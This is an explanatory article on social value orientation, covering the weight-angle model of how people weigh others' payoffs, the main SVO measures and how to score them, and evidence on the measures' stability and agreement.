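# Social value orientation: defining prosociality by how people weigh others' outcomes

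## What social value orientation is and where the idea came from

Social value orientation (SVO) is a person's preference about how to divide outcomes, usually money or points, between themselves and someone else. Social psychologists developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s, when they repeatedly saw some players in simple experimental games give up part of their own gain to help the other player, and a few do so to keep the other player behind.

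Suppose a person chooses one of three ways to allot points to themselves and to a stranger they will never knowingly meet. Option A gives the chooser 480 points and the stranger 80, option B gives them 540 and 280, and option C gives them 480 each. Van Lange, Otten and colleagues (1997), in *Development of Prosocial, Individualistic, and Competitive Orientations*, put this item first in a set of nine that researchers now call the Triple Dominance Measure. An individualist chooses B because it gives the chooser the most points. A competitor chooses A because it puts them 400 points ahead of the stranger, compared with 260 under B. A prosocial chooses C, which has the largest total (960 points, against 820 for B) and leaves nobody ahead. The competitor and the prosocial both give up the 60 extra points they would get from B, but for opposite purposes.

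An individualist maximises their own outcome and is indifferent to the other's. A competitor maximises their advantage over the other, even if that leaves them with less. A prosocial prefers high joint outcomes, equal outcomes, or both. Researchers often group individualists and competitors as "proself". They also recognise an altruist, who maximises the other's outcome regardless of their own, though an altruist would answer the item above just as a prosocial does. *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors*, a recent study of how the measures differ, puts the usual shares at 50 to 60 per cent prosocials, 20 to 30 per cent individualists and 5 to 10 per cent competitors. Altruists are very rare in games between strangers.

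### Outcome weights as an angle

The types look like separate boxes, but they also fit on one scale. Draw a plane with a person's own outcome on the horizontal axis and the other's outcome on the vertical axis, so that every payoff pair is a point. A preference is then a direction across the plane, the direction in which things get better from that person's point of view. Griesinger and Livingston (1973), in *Toward a model of interpersonal motivation in experimental games*, described preferences geometrically in this way, with a single parameter for the relative weights a person puts on the two outcomes. They showed that the earlier types were particular values of that parameter. Written as a utility function, a formula that scores each option by how much the person wants it, the idea is:

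utility = cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × other's payoff

The angle φ is the weight angle. At 0° the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so only the person's own payoff counts, and this is the idealised individualist. At 45° the two weights are equal and positive (the prosocial). At 90° only the other's payoff counts (the altruist), and at −45° the other's payoff counts as much as one's own but with a minus sign (the competitor). Applied to the three options above, the formula gives these scores:

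| Weight angle | A (480, 80) | B (540, 280) | C (480, 480) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90°, altruist | 80 | 280 | 480 | C |
| 45°, prosocial | 396 | 580 | 679 | C |
| 0°, individualist | 480 | 540 | 480 | B |
| −45°, competitor | 283 | 184 | 0 | A |

The tangent of φ is the most points a person will give up to bring the other person one more point. In moving from B to C, the chooser loses 60 points and the stranger gains 200, so the chooser gives up 0.3 of a point for each point the stranger gains. Anyone whose tangent is above 0.3, a weight angle above about 17°, will choose C. By the same calculation, anyone below about −17° will choose A. A person at 20° and a person at 80° therefore give the same answer to this item, although the first would give up only about a third of a point to bring the stranger one point and the second would give up more than five.

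A person's weight angle φ is easier to recover when the payoff pairs lie on a circle. A pair at angle θ on a circle of radius r is worth r × cos(θ − φ) to that person, which is largest when θ equals φ. So a person free to choose any point on the circle picks the one at angle φ, and an experimenter can read the angle from that choice.

Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013), in *Reciprocity as an individual difference*, gave 148 people a single choice among four such points, with real money at stake. With angles measured from a centre at (50, 50), 4.1 per cent chose the competitive option (85 for self and 15 for the other, at −45°), 16.9 per cent the individualistic one (100 and 50, at 0°), 73.6 per cent the prosocial one (85 and 85, at 45°) and 5.4 per cent the altruistic one (50 and 100, at 90°). The prosocial share is well above the usual range, and one choice is weak evidence about any one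 person because it can't show whether they choose consistently.

In *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) point out that the economist's assumption of narrow self-interest is itself one SVO among many on this scale, the perfectly individualistic one. They see SVO as compatible with rational choice theory. A person who gives up 60 points so that a stranger gets 200 may be maximising as strictly as anyone else, but maximising something other than their own points.

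### Why the other player has no move

The idea of social value orientation grew out of experiments in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on several people at once. The most famous case in game theory is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator nothing. Each player then earns one more by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. Yet both players would have earned more if both had cooperated. A social dilemma is any situation, whether it involves two people or a whole city, in which each person gains by acting selfishly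 but everyone ends up worse off if all act selfishly than if all cooperate.

A player's move in this game depends on both what they want and what they expect the other player to do, and a psychologist can't separate the two from the move alone. A player who defects may want the 4, or may want mutual cooperation but fear ending up with nothing. In *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues read the two moves as signs of trust and suspicion, which are beliefs about the other player rather than preferences over payoffs.

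In 1968, David Messick and Charles McClintock used decomposed games, in which a person chooses among pairs of payoffs for self and other, and the other person can't change the result. Because the chooser doesn't have to predict what the other person will do, the choice should reflect preference alone. Economists call this arrangement a dictator game.

The word "decomposed" had a slightly different sense a few years earlier, and the older work shows a limit of the method. Keiffer and Deutsch, in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, describe a version of the prisoner's dilemma that Pruitt devised in 1965, in which both players still moved but each move carried its own payoffs. For example, cooperating might give 0 to oneself and 3 to the other, while defecting gives 1 to oneself and nothing to the other. Or cooperating might give 1 to oneself and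 2 to the other, while defecting gives 2 to oneself and takes 1 from the other. Adding up the payoffs from both players' moves gives the payoffs of the game above in either version, so on paper the two are the same game.

Pruitt's players cooperated more in two of his three decomposed games than when they saw the ordinary table of payoffs, and less in the third. Fixed weights on own and other's payoffs cannot explain these differences, because cooperating lowers the player's payoff by the same amount and raises the other's by the same amount in every version of the same game. Pruitt suggested that players either reacted differently to each other's moves or formed different goals as the rounds went by. Either way, their choices depended on more than outcome weights when a second player was also moving.

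Later researchers did not always exclude the second player completely. Van Lange and colleagues wanted the situation to feel interdependent, so in the instructions for their nine items they told participants that the "Other" would also be making choices, and that those choices would bring points to both of them. The stranger's choices cannot change the three pairs on the page, but a participant who imagines a generous or mean stranger may well answer with that stranger in mind.

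### Given payoffs and effective payoffs

Harold Kelley and John Thibaut's interdependence theory (1978) links preferences measured when only one person chooses to behaviour in situations where others choose too. *Social Propensities* (2017) describes the theory as essentially a psychological adaptation of game theory. It distinguishes the given matrix, which contains the payoffs before anyone considers anyone else, from the effective matrix, which contains the payoffs as a person sees them after taking the other into account. People act on the effective matrix. *Self-Interest and Beyond* (Van Lange, De Cremer and colleagues, 2007) illustrates this with two partners who want to go to the cinema together but prefer different films. The given matrix consists of how much each partner likes each film. If one of them also cares whether the other has a good evening, the values change, and that person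 may give in without feeling that they have lost.

Each row below shows what the four possible results of the prisoner's dilemma above are worth to one player, under a different rule for transforming the payoffs.

| What the player values | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff (given matrix) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Joint payoff | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
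| Advantage over the other | 0 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Small differences | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

A player who values the joint payoff does better by cooperating, whether the other cooperates (6 rather than 4) or defects (4 rather than 2). A player who values advantage always does better by defecting. But a player who wants only small differences, as in the last row, should make the same choice as the other and so has to guess what the other will do.

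The two lines of work influenced each other. Thibaut and Kelley's first version of their theory, in 1959, largely took rational self-interest as its starting point. According to Van Lange and colleagues, early research on SVO by Messick, McClintock and others inspired the idea of transformation. *Social Propensities* points out that psychologists had defined, formalised and tested many of these ideas well before economists took up similar questions under the name of social preferences.

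Interdependence theorists expected a person's habit of transformation to grow out of experience with other people. In a study of 631 Dutch adults, most of them young, Van Lange and colleagues found that prosocials had 2.03 siblings on average, individualists 1.63 and competitors 1.71. They suggested that children in larger families get more practice at sharing scarce things, but acknowledged that several specific explanations could account for the result. In another study, they found a higher proportion of prosocials in middle and old age than in early adulthood. These findings fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because they are correlations and the sibling gap is less than half a child.

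### Joint gain and equality

The table of transformations includes two reasons to call someone prosocial, joint gain and equality, but the angle's formula, with cos φ and sin φ, represents only joint gain. For example, 100 for self and 50 for the other has the same total as 75 each, so the two pairs get the same score at 45°. A person who cares about equality would prefer 75 each.

Paul Van Lange's 1999 model added equality to the account. In that model, a prosocial wants to increase joint outcomes and also to reduce the difference between the two people's outcomes. This definition had already appeared in the 1997 paper. In the item with 480, 540 and 480 points, option C is best on both counts, so choosing it does not show which of the two the person cared about. Murphy and colleagues complained in 2011 that no earlier measure had separated the two motives.

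Adding a term to the utility function fixes this problem. Ackermann and colleagues give an example in which utility is one's own payoff, plus α times the other's payoff, minus β times the absolute difference between them. The weight α corresponds to the angle, and β measures inequality aversion, a preference for smaller differences between the two payoffs. When β is zero, the function carries the same information as the angle, at least for anyone who puts a positive weight on their own payoff. When β is above zero, a person whose α is 1 prefers 75 each to 100 for themselves and 50 for the other.

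A preference for equality may be less specific to prosocials than the 1999 model suggests. *Are prosocials unique in their egalitarianism* (van den Bergh, Dewitte and de Cremer, 2006) reports experiments in which individualists demanded equal outcomes in interdependent situations, just as prosocials did. It concludes that fairness norms may override SVO. If so, some of what looks like a prosocial preference is a rule that people of every type follow when the situation calls for it.

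### A definition by what people want

SVO rests on the assumption that a person's social motives show in their social preferences, which Maccrimmon and Messick (1976) stated explicitly in *A framework for social motives*. Calling someone prosocial in this sense describes what they want, and their observed choices are only evidence of it.

Other researchers use "prosocial" differently. *Let's call it altruism!*, a psychological classification of altruism and related behaviour, defines prosocial behaviour as voluntary helping, whatever the helper's reasons. In *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues start from the observation that humans and many other animals act in ways that benefit others, which emphasizes the act and its effect. A shopkeeper who gives honest change only for fear of losing customers still helps them, so the act may count as prosocial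 if judged by its effects, but under SVO the shopkeeper is an individualist.

Sometimes behaviour cannot distinguish the types, even in principle. Van Lange and colleagues describe a couple, John and Mary, planning a summer holiday. If John wants the beach and Mary wants Paris, each has a chance to show concern for the other. But if both want Paris, they will go there whatever their orientations are, and an observer will learn nothing about how much either cares for the other. For predicting cooperation, it matters more that prosocial people do not always cooperate. Someone who would gladly take 480 points each may still defect in a prisoner's dilemma if they expect the other player to defect.

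## Choosing a measure and scoring it

Psychologists mostly measure social value orientation with one of three sets of decomposed games: the Triple Dominance Measure, the Ring Measure or the Slider Measure. The Slider Measure is the best choice for most studies because it is short and gives everyone a score. Researchers studying competitors need the Triple Dominance Measure, which has a competitive option in every item. The Ring Measure suits researchers who want to estimate the weight angle or allow for unusual preferences, including a participant's wish to lose points.

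### The Triple Dominance Measure

All nine items of the Triple Dominance Measure resemble the choice between 480/480, 540/280 and 480/80. The prosocial option gives both people the same amount, from 480 to 520 points. The individualistic option gives the chooser 50 to 70 points more than that and the other person about 300. The competitive option gives the chooser about as much as the prosocial one, but gives the other person only 80 to 120.

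A person who makes at least six choices of one type gets that label, and anyone else is unclassified. In a sample of 573 people in Amsterdam, Van Lange and colleagues counted 248 prosocials, 164 individualists and 46 competitors, and could not classify the other 115. Some of the unclassified may have answered carelessly, but others may have had mixed preferences. *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors* gives the example of someone who makes five prosocial and four individualistic choices because they are partly one and partly the other.

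The six-choice rule screens out most people who don't read the items. The order of the options varies, so someone who circles the same letter all nine times makes exactly three choices of each type. Someone who chooses at random has only about a 13 per cent chance of getting a label.

The nine items are so similar that answering all of them reveals little more about how prosocial a person is than answering one. Someone with a fixed weight angle chooses the prosocial option over the individualistic one if their angle is above the item's threshold, which ranges from 13° to 20° across the items. They reach six prosocial choices at about 17° and make all nine above 20°.

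### The Ring Measure

The Ring Measure has 24 choices, each between two neighbouring points on a circle of payoffs. The original version centres the circle on zero for both people, so many of the payoffs are losses. In a sample item from the instrument sheet *Ring Measure of Social Values*, the first option is $14.50 for the chooser and −$3.90 for the other person, and the second is $13.00 and −$7.00. The second option is worse for both people, so only someone willing to give up $1.50 to take $3.10 from the other person would choose it. That person's weight angle would be below about −26°.

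To score the measure, a researcher adds up the chooser's payoffs and the other person's payoffs separately across the 24 choices, then treats the two totals as the coordinates of an arrow from the centre. In each choice, someone with a fixed weight angle picks the point nearer to that angle. Overall, they pick the nearest point twice, the point opposite it never, and every other point once. The points picked once cancel out in opposite pairs, leaving an arrow twice as long as the circle's radius that points to the point nearest their weight angle. Since the 24 points are 15° apart, a consistent person's Ring score is within 7.5° of their weight angle. Inconsistent choices make the arrow shorter.

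When Murphy and colleagues gave 56 people all three measures, only 55 per cent gave internally consistent answers on the Ring Measure. Its 24 choices also take longer than the six or nine of the other measures, and some of its payoffs are losses, which makes it awkward to pay people real money. Murphy and colleagues avoided losses by using payoffs between 0 and 100.

### The Slider Measure

The Slider Measure starts from the four payoff pairs that Ackermann and colleagues offered as a single choice. With the chooser's own payoff first, the pairs represent four ideal types: the altruist (50, 100), the prosocial (85, 85), the individualist (100, 50) and the competitor (85, 15). The six main items are the straight lines that connect these points. On paper, a person sees nine payoff pairs spaced along each line, marks the one they like best and writes down the two amounts, which lets the researcher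 check whether they understood the task. Online, they drag a slider instead.

The researcher then averages the six amounts the person gave themselves and the six they gave the other, and calculates:

Slider score = arctan((mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50))

The formula subtracts 50 because the four points lie on a circle centred at (50, 50). The table shows the scores for two full sets of answers.

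| Item | Ends of the line | Inequality-averse prosocial | Perfect competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (85, 85) and (85, 15) | (85, 85) | (85, 15) |
| 2 | (85, 15) and (100, 50) | (100, 50) | (85, 15) |
| 3 | (50, 100) and (85, 85) | (85, 85) | (85, 85) |
| 4 | (50, 100) and (85, 15) | (63, 68) | (85, 15) |
| 5 | (100, 50) and (50, 100) | (75, 75) | (100, 50) |
| 6 | (100, 50) and (85, 85) | (85, 85) | (100, 50) |
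| Mean | | (82.17, 74.67) | (90, 38.33) |
| Mean minus 50 | | (32.17, 24.67) | (40, −11.67) |
| Slider score | | 37.48° | −16.26° |

An inequality-averse person picks the smallest difference available on each line. Item 2 has no equal split, so they choose (100, 50). On item 4, the closest to equal of the nine printed pairs is (63, 68). With a continuous slider, they could choose about 64.6 for each person, and their score would be 36.6°.

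Every possible set of answers gives a score between −16.26°, the perfect competitor's, and 61.39°, the perfect altruist's. Murphy and colleagues divide this range into four categories:

- competitors score below −12.04°
- individualists score from −12.04° to 22.45°
- prosocials score from 22.45° to 57.15°
- altruists score above 57.15°

Each boundary is halfway between the scores of neighbouring ideal types. A perfect individualist can score anything from −7.82° to 7.82°, because every option in item 1 gives the chooser 85, leaving them no reason to prefer one over another. A perfect prosocial who wants high joint outcomes scores at least 37.09°. The boundary between individualists and prosocials is midway between 7.82° and 37.09°, at 22.45°.

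The competitor category is only about four degrees wide, so one answer can move someone out of it. Suppose the perfect competitor in the table chooses (100, 50) on item 2 instead of (85, 15) and changes nothing else. Their mean becomes (92.5, 44.17), their score rises to −7.82°, and they count as an individualist. Even choosing the middle option, (93, 33), would reclassify them, with a score of −11.84°.

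Few items on this measure distinguish competitors from individualists. On items 3 to 6, the option that puts the chooser furthest ahead also pays the chooser most, so the two groups should answer alike. *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors* tested this with 8,021 people, mostly students, from 31 countries and regions, and classified them with the Triple Dominance Measure. Individualists and competitors gave nearly the same answers on items 3, 5 and 6 and differed only slightly on item 4. Item 1 separated them best, with an average angle of 29.8° for individualists and −0.9° for competitors. The difficulty of separating the two groups with this measure is the main reason to prefer the Triple Dominance Measure in a study of competitors.

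### Why the Slider score is not the weight angle

The Slider score and the weight angle are different numbers, although both are in degrees and both rise as a person cares more about the other's payoff. Researchers who treat them as the same will get the weights wrong.

Moving along a straight line changes the two payoffs at a constant rate, so for someone with a fixed weight angle φ, utility rises all the way, falls all the way, or stays the same. They always choose an end of the line unless they are indifferent between all its points. Each item therefore has one weight angle at which the preferred end changes.

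On item 1 the chooser's own payoff is fixed, so anyone with a weight angle φ above 0° picks (85, 85) and anyone below 0° picks (85, 15). On item 2, picking (85, 15) means giving up 15 points to deny the other person 35. Only someone with tan φ below −15/35, or φ below −23.2°, would do that.

The other four items measure how much the chooser will give up to help the other person. On item 4, choosing (50, 100) means giving up 35 points so that the other person gains 85. The chooser switches to that option at the weight angle whose tangent is 35/85, which is 22.4°. On item 6, choosing (85, 85) means giving up 15 points so that the other person gains 35, and the switch is at 23.2°. On item 5, the chooser gives up 50 points and the other person gains 50, so the switch is at 45°. On item 3, the chooser would have to give up 35 points for the other person to gain 15, and nobody with a weight angle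 below 66.8° does so.

The next table starts from the perfect competitor's answers and changes one answer at a time as φ rises.

| Item that switches | New choice | Switches at φ = | Slider score until the next switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | −16.26° |
| 2 | (100, 50) | −23.2° | −7.82° |
| 1 | (85, 85) | 0° | 7.82° |
| 4 | (50, 100) | 22.4° | 28.61° |
| 6 | (85, 85) | 23.2° | 37.09° |
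| 5 | (50, 100) | 45° | 52.91° |
| 3 | (50, 100) | 66.8° | 61.39° |

People who weigh payoffs this way can get only seven scores, unless their weight angle is exactly at a switch. Everyone with a weight angle between about 23° and 45° scores 37.09°, and everyone between 45° and about 67° scores 52.91°. Two people at 44° and 46° have almost the same preferences, yet their scores are nearly 16 degrees apart. A pure altruist, at 90°, scores 61.39°.

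Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their six lines cover only part of the plane and bring the scores closer together, but argue that this doesn't harm the measure's validity. They are right if the aim is to rank people, since the scores in the table never fall as φ rises. But they also describe the score as a ratio-level measurement, which would mean that a score of 40° shows twice as much of something as a score of 20°. If concern for the other person means the weight on their payoff, a score of 40° doesn't show twice as much concern.

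The difference matters most when researchers put the score into a model. *A flexible z-Tree and oTree implementation of the Social Value Orientation SliderMeasure* (Crosetto, Weisel and Winter, 2019) provides widely useful software that runs the measure and also reports a weight, α, equal to the tangent of the Slider score. The paper suggests using α in a utility function of the form own payoff + α × other's payoff, and gives the example of a person with a score of 22.8° and an α of 0.42. But someone who maximised own payoff + 0.42 × other's payoff would have a weight angle of 22.8° and, according to the table, a Slider score of 28.61°. The error is larger at the extremes. The conversion gives a pure altruist an α of 1.83, as if they still cared about their own payoff, and gives a competitor with a weight angle of −45° an α of −0.29 when the true figure is −1.

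A researcher who needs a weight should fit the utility function directly to the six choices. *Social Propensities* takes a related approach: it compares a person's choices with those predicted by several rules, such as maximising joint outcomes or minimising differences, and finds the rule that matches best. Even a good fit leaves a wide range of possible weights. Six choices that give 37.09° show only that the person values a point for the other at between 0.43 and 1 of their own.

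The same arithmetic explains how two measures can give different labels to someone whose choices are consistent. Someone at 20° makes eight prosocial choices out of nine on the Triple Dominance Measure, but scores 7.82° on the Slider Measure and so counts as an individualist. Someone at −20° is a competitor on the first measure and an individualist on the second.

People often choose points between the ends of the lines, which a fixed weight angle can't explain. Some want equal outcomes, like the person who scored 37.48° above. Others may be unsure, or may feel that a middle option is a fair compromise. A score between the seven values in the table is therefore a sign that something other than a fixed weight affected the choices, not a more precise measurement of that weight.

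### Separating joint gain from equality

The main items barely separate the two motives behind prosocial choices. Someone who wants equality scores 37.48°, which falls within the range of 37.09° to 52.91° for someone who wants high joint outcomes. Murphy and colleagues designed the nine optional items to tell the two motives apart.

Every optional line crosses the diagonal where both people get the same. Item 7, for example, runs from (100, 50) to (70, 100). An individualist would pick (100, 50). A person who wants equality stops at about 81 points each, for a total of 162.5. A person who wants the highest total picks (70, 100), which totals 170 but leaves them 30 points behind. Item 9 runs from (100, 70) to (50, 100). The equal point is again about 81 each, but the highest total is at (100, 70), where the chooser is 30 points ahead. Someone who picks (70, 100) on item 7 and (100, 70) on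 item 9 is maximizing the total, regardless of who gets more.

On three of the nine lines (items 8, 11 and 13), the combined payoff is the same at every point, so choices can reveal a wish for equality but not for joint gain. Researchers can analyse these items separately as ordinary dictator games.

To score the optional items, a researcher measures how far each choice is from the equal point and how far it is from the point with the highest total, and averages each distance. The index is:

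distance from equality / (distance from equality + distance from highest total)

An index of 0 means perfect inequality aversion and 1 means perfect joint gain maximisation. A person who always stops halfway between the two points gets 0.5. The index makes sense only for prosocial people, because an individualist's choices follow neither rule. Crosetto and colleagues' software enters −99 for everyone else, and a researcher who doesn't treat that value as missing data will get incorrect averages.

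Murphy and colleagues calculated the index for 79 consistently prosocial people. The most common result was perfect joint gain maximisation, at 29 per cent, but they put 54 per cent of the group closer to inequality aversion, which would mean an index below 0.5. The median would then also be below 0.5, but they report 0.571. Either one of the figures is wrong or the scale is reversed in part of the analysis. The results are enough to conclude that prosocials differ widely in what they want, but not which motive is more common.

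The nine items more than double the length of the measure. They are worth including if the study is about fairness, or if its predictions depend on whether prosocial people would accept an unequal split with a higher total. They add little if the researcher only wants to know how much people care about others in general.

### Payment and the other person

Researchers can use hypothetical points or real money. Van Lange and colleagues asked people to imagine that the points were valuable to both themselves and the other person. When Murphy and colleagues compared the three measures, they used a lottery. At each session they drew four people, picked one allocation decision from each and carried it out, paying half a Swiss franc per point. Paying for only one decision keeps the answers separate. If all six counted, a person could be generous on one line and selfish on the next to reach an overall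 division they liked, so no single answer would show their preference.

According to *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors*, research has so far found no pronounced difference between real and hypothetical payment, despite a common belief that people become more selfish when the money is real. Hypothetical points are good enough for comparing people. Researchers making claims about how much people will really give up should still pay participants, because even a small average difference could matter.

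Researchers who want to pay real money but can't afford up to 100 euros or dollars per decision can scale the payoffs down, but they must also scale down the 50 in the formula to match. If the payoffs are halved and the researcher still subtracts 50, the perfect competitor's score comes out at 80.8°. That is above the highest possible score, so checking the range will catch this mistake.

Payment also requires a rule for who gives to whom. Murphy and colleagues used a ring, in which A gives to B, B gives to C, and so on until the last person gives to A. Everyone's decision can count, but everyone also receives money from someone else. Crosetto and colleagues added a second rule, which pairs people and randomly picks one member of each pair to be the giver. They suggest that this may reduce indirect reciprocity, where A is generous to B because A expects generosity from someone else. But each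 person's choices then have only a 50% chance of counting, which may make people answer more strategically, or more as they think they should.

Pairs are also better for studying equality, because the two people get exactly the amounts shown on the screen. In a ring, a person who chooses 75 each also receives an unknown amount from a third person, so the chooser and the recipient probably won't end up equal.

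The description of the other person also matters. The Slider Measure and the Triple Dominance Measure both use a stranger. The instrument sheet *Social Value Orientation (SVO) Slider* specifies random and anonymous matching. Anonymity is important because people may treat a friend, a rival or someone who has just cheated them very differently from a stranger. Ackermann and colleagues studied how allocation choices respond to information about the other person's intentions or past behaviour. Researchers who want to measure a person's general orientation should therefore give no such information and run the measure before any game in which participants learn about each other. If a study is about a particular relationship, researchers can name the other person, but the score then describes how the participant feels about that person.

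Crosetto and colleagues' programs run the Slider Measure in z-Tree and oTree, two common platforms for computerised experiments. *svotree* runs and scores both the Slider and Triple Dominance Measures in oTree. Shuffling the items is worthwhile if the software allows it. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) found that item order can affect even language models' answers.

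### Checking for careless answers

The six main items of the Slider Measure compare each of the four ideal points with every other, so they give a full ranking. A researcher can use this to check whether a person's preferences are transitive, meaning that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. For example, a person fails this check if they lean towards (85, 85) over (100, 50) on item 6, (100, 50) over (50, 100) on item 5, and (50, 100) over (85, 85) on item 3.

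Murphy and colleagues found that 98 per cent of their participants passed. In the much larger international sample of *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors*, 780 of the 8,021 participants failed, or about 10 per cent. Leaving them out gave similar results. Most studies don't exclude people who fail.

Passing the transitivity check is weak evidence that someone paid attention. A person who picked an end of each line by tossing a coin would produce one of 64 equally likely patterns. Of these, 24 are transitive, so that person would pass 37.5 per cent of the time. If all 780 people who failed had answered this way, we would expect about 470 of those who passed to have done the same.

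The check also misses people who mark the middle of every line. If the researcher reads the middle as indifference, these people are indifferent between all four points, so their answers are perfectly transitive. They score 22.9° on the paper version, just above the boundary between individualists and prosocials, and count as prosocial. Random answers average almost the same score, so careless participants will tend to score near that boundary. Researchers should check the raw answers for runs of middle marks, and on paper they can compare each mark with the amounts the person wrote beside it.

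### Scores or categories

Murphy and colleagues recommend against turning Slider scores into categories. The boundary at 22.45° separates people at 22° and 23° but groups people at 23° with people at 57°. A researcher who keeps only the category loses most of the information in the six answers and will need more participants to detect the same effect.

*Wherefore Art Thou Competitors* compared how well the Slider score and the Slider category predicted four outcomes in the same people. The outcomes were general trust, two guesses about how many people would return a lost wallet, and social mindfulness, which is how often someone leaves the next person a choice (for example, by not taking the only orange cap). The score gave a better fit for all four. On the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure of fit where lower is better, the score's advantage ranged from 15 points for one of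 the wallet questions to 132 for social mindfulness. Both predictors came from the same six answers, so the category's worse fit must come from dividing the score into categories.

Researchers may still want categories if they need groups made up of only one type, or if they have a theory about competitors that a single scale from low to high can't express. In the same comparison, Triple Dominance categories predicted social mindfulness slightly better than Slider categories did, perhaps because leaving someone without a choice can be a hostile act.

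Some evidence suggests that people come in types. Murphy and colleagues found two clusters of scores, and the most common score was 7.82°. That is the score of someone who always takes the most for themselves but gives the other person as much as possible on the one line where their own payoff is fixed. *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors* describes a 2023 study by Fehr and colleagues in which Swiss participants chose along sliders covering a fuller range of preferences. The study still found three separate groups: individualistic, altruistic and inequality-averse people, where "altruistic" meant willing to raise others' payoffs without sacrificing their own. These groups don't match the Slider Measure's four categories, so evidence for types doesn't support a boundary at 22.45°. A researcher who needs groups from Slider data should also report the results for the continuous score.

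## Checking whether the scores are stable and the measures agree

People's Slider Measure scores are fairly stable, even over four years. But the Slider Measure and the Triple Dominance Measure classify about three in ten people differently, and agreement is lowest on who is a competitor.

### Stability over weeks and months

To test stability, researchers give people the same measure twice and correlate the scores. A correlation of 1 means the first scores predict the second perfectly, and 0 means they don't predict them at all. Murphy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.915 for 46 people who took the Slider Measure twice, a week apart. The correlation for the Ring Measure was only 0.599 among 44 people, though they took it two weeks apart. Both samples were small. A result of 0.915 from 46 people is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.85 to 0.95, and larger studies have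 found lower figures.

In the same study, 89 per cent of people kept their Slider category, but only 70 per cent kept their Triple Dominance category. Almost all of this gap comes from people whom the Triple Dominance Measure could not classify. Ten people had no category in the first session, and nine of them had one a week later. Of the 35 people who had a category both times, 31 kept the same one, also 89 per cent.

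A much larger study, *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* (de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra, 2022), followed 495 people from a representative Dutch panel. They took the Slider Measure once a month from January to June 2021, with hypothetical payoffs. Correlations between pairs of months ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. Among the 230 people who took part every time, the intraclass correlation was 0.78, which means that lasting differences between people accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in scores. These figures exclude about 14 per cent of responses as inconsistent. A stricter filter raised the intraclass correlation to 0.90 but left only 103 people, so readers need to know the exclusion rule to interpret a reliability figure.

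People answered less consistently at first than they did later. The correlation between January and February was 0.75, while the correlation between March and June was 0.81, despite the longer gap. The share of people who changed category fell from 17 per cent between the first two months to 9 per cent between the last two. The average change in score fell from 5.0° to 3.7°. (The paper's overall average of 3.36° is too low, apparently because it counts everyone's first month as a change of zero.)

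Bakker and Dijkstra (2021), in *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, also found that the Slider Measure was the most stable of the three. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues report that 78 per cent of the students in that study had the same Slider category after three months, compared with 71 per cent for the Ring Measure and 67 per cent for the Triple Dominance Measure.

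Reyna and colleagues (2018) found much lower stability in one group. When they retested Argentine students after a week, the correlation was 0.75 when the points were hypothetical, but 0.35 among 62 students who answered for money. Payment alone is unlikely to be the cause, since Murphy and colleagues also paid people and found the highest correlation of all.

### The four-year panel

The longest study is *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures* by Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025). They recruited 1,009 US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them the Slider Measure up to six times between 2015 and 2019. One randomly chosen decision counted for money, at half a cent per point. By the last session 397 people remained, and the researchers found no sign that dropping out was related to people's scores.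 The table shows how well people kept their rank between sessions.

| Session | Start | 1 week | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.79 | | | | |
| 6 months | 0.67 | 0.71 | | | |
| 1 year | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.80 | | |
| 2 years | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.81 | |
| 4 years | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The correlation with people's first answers fell from 0.79 after a week to 0.58 after four years. But answers from the last two sessions correlated at 0.78, even though the sessions were two years apart. Practice may make people's answers steadier, as it seems to have done in the Dutch study, or the people who stay in a panel for four years may be more careful. Most studies measure SVO only once, so they rely on people's first answers, which are the least consistent.

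A correlation of 0.79 still leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one person. Scores in this sample had a standard deviation of about 14°, so a single score typically differs from the person's average by about 6°. Someone who scores 28° may well score below the 22.45° boundary next time and be classified as an individualist.

The group's average score fell by only about 0.6° a year. Older participants scored about 1° higher per decade of age, so ageing is unlikely to explain the fall. Familiarity with the task or changes in American society could explain it, but the study can't separate the two. Women scored 2.6° higher than men on average, and their scores were just as stable. Older people's scores changed less than younger people's.

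### Whether SVO counts as a trait

A personality trait is a lasting pattern in how someone thinks, feels and acts. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues concluded that their results support calling SVO a trait. Frei and colleagues were more cautious and placed the Slider Measure between personality traits and single acts.

They based this on a comparison with other measures. Over four years, the Slider Measure had a correlation of 0.58, well above a dictator game (0.45) and a prisoner's dilemma (0.29) but below a questionnaire about recent altruistic acts (0.71). The personality scales mostly had higher correlations too. A ten-question test of the Big Five, the most widely used set of personality traits, had correlations of 0.74 to 0.84 over three and a half years. Another team found four-year correlations of 0.64 to 0.74 for a full Big Five test.

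Part of the Slider Measure's advantage over the games comes from its length. Each game was a single choice, while the Slider score averages six, which cancels out some of the noise. But length is not the whole explanation, because one Slider item, the line between the altruistic and competitive points, had a four-year correlation of 0.55 by itself. A player's choice in the prisoner's dilemma also depends on what they expect the other player to do, which can change while their preferences stay the same.

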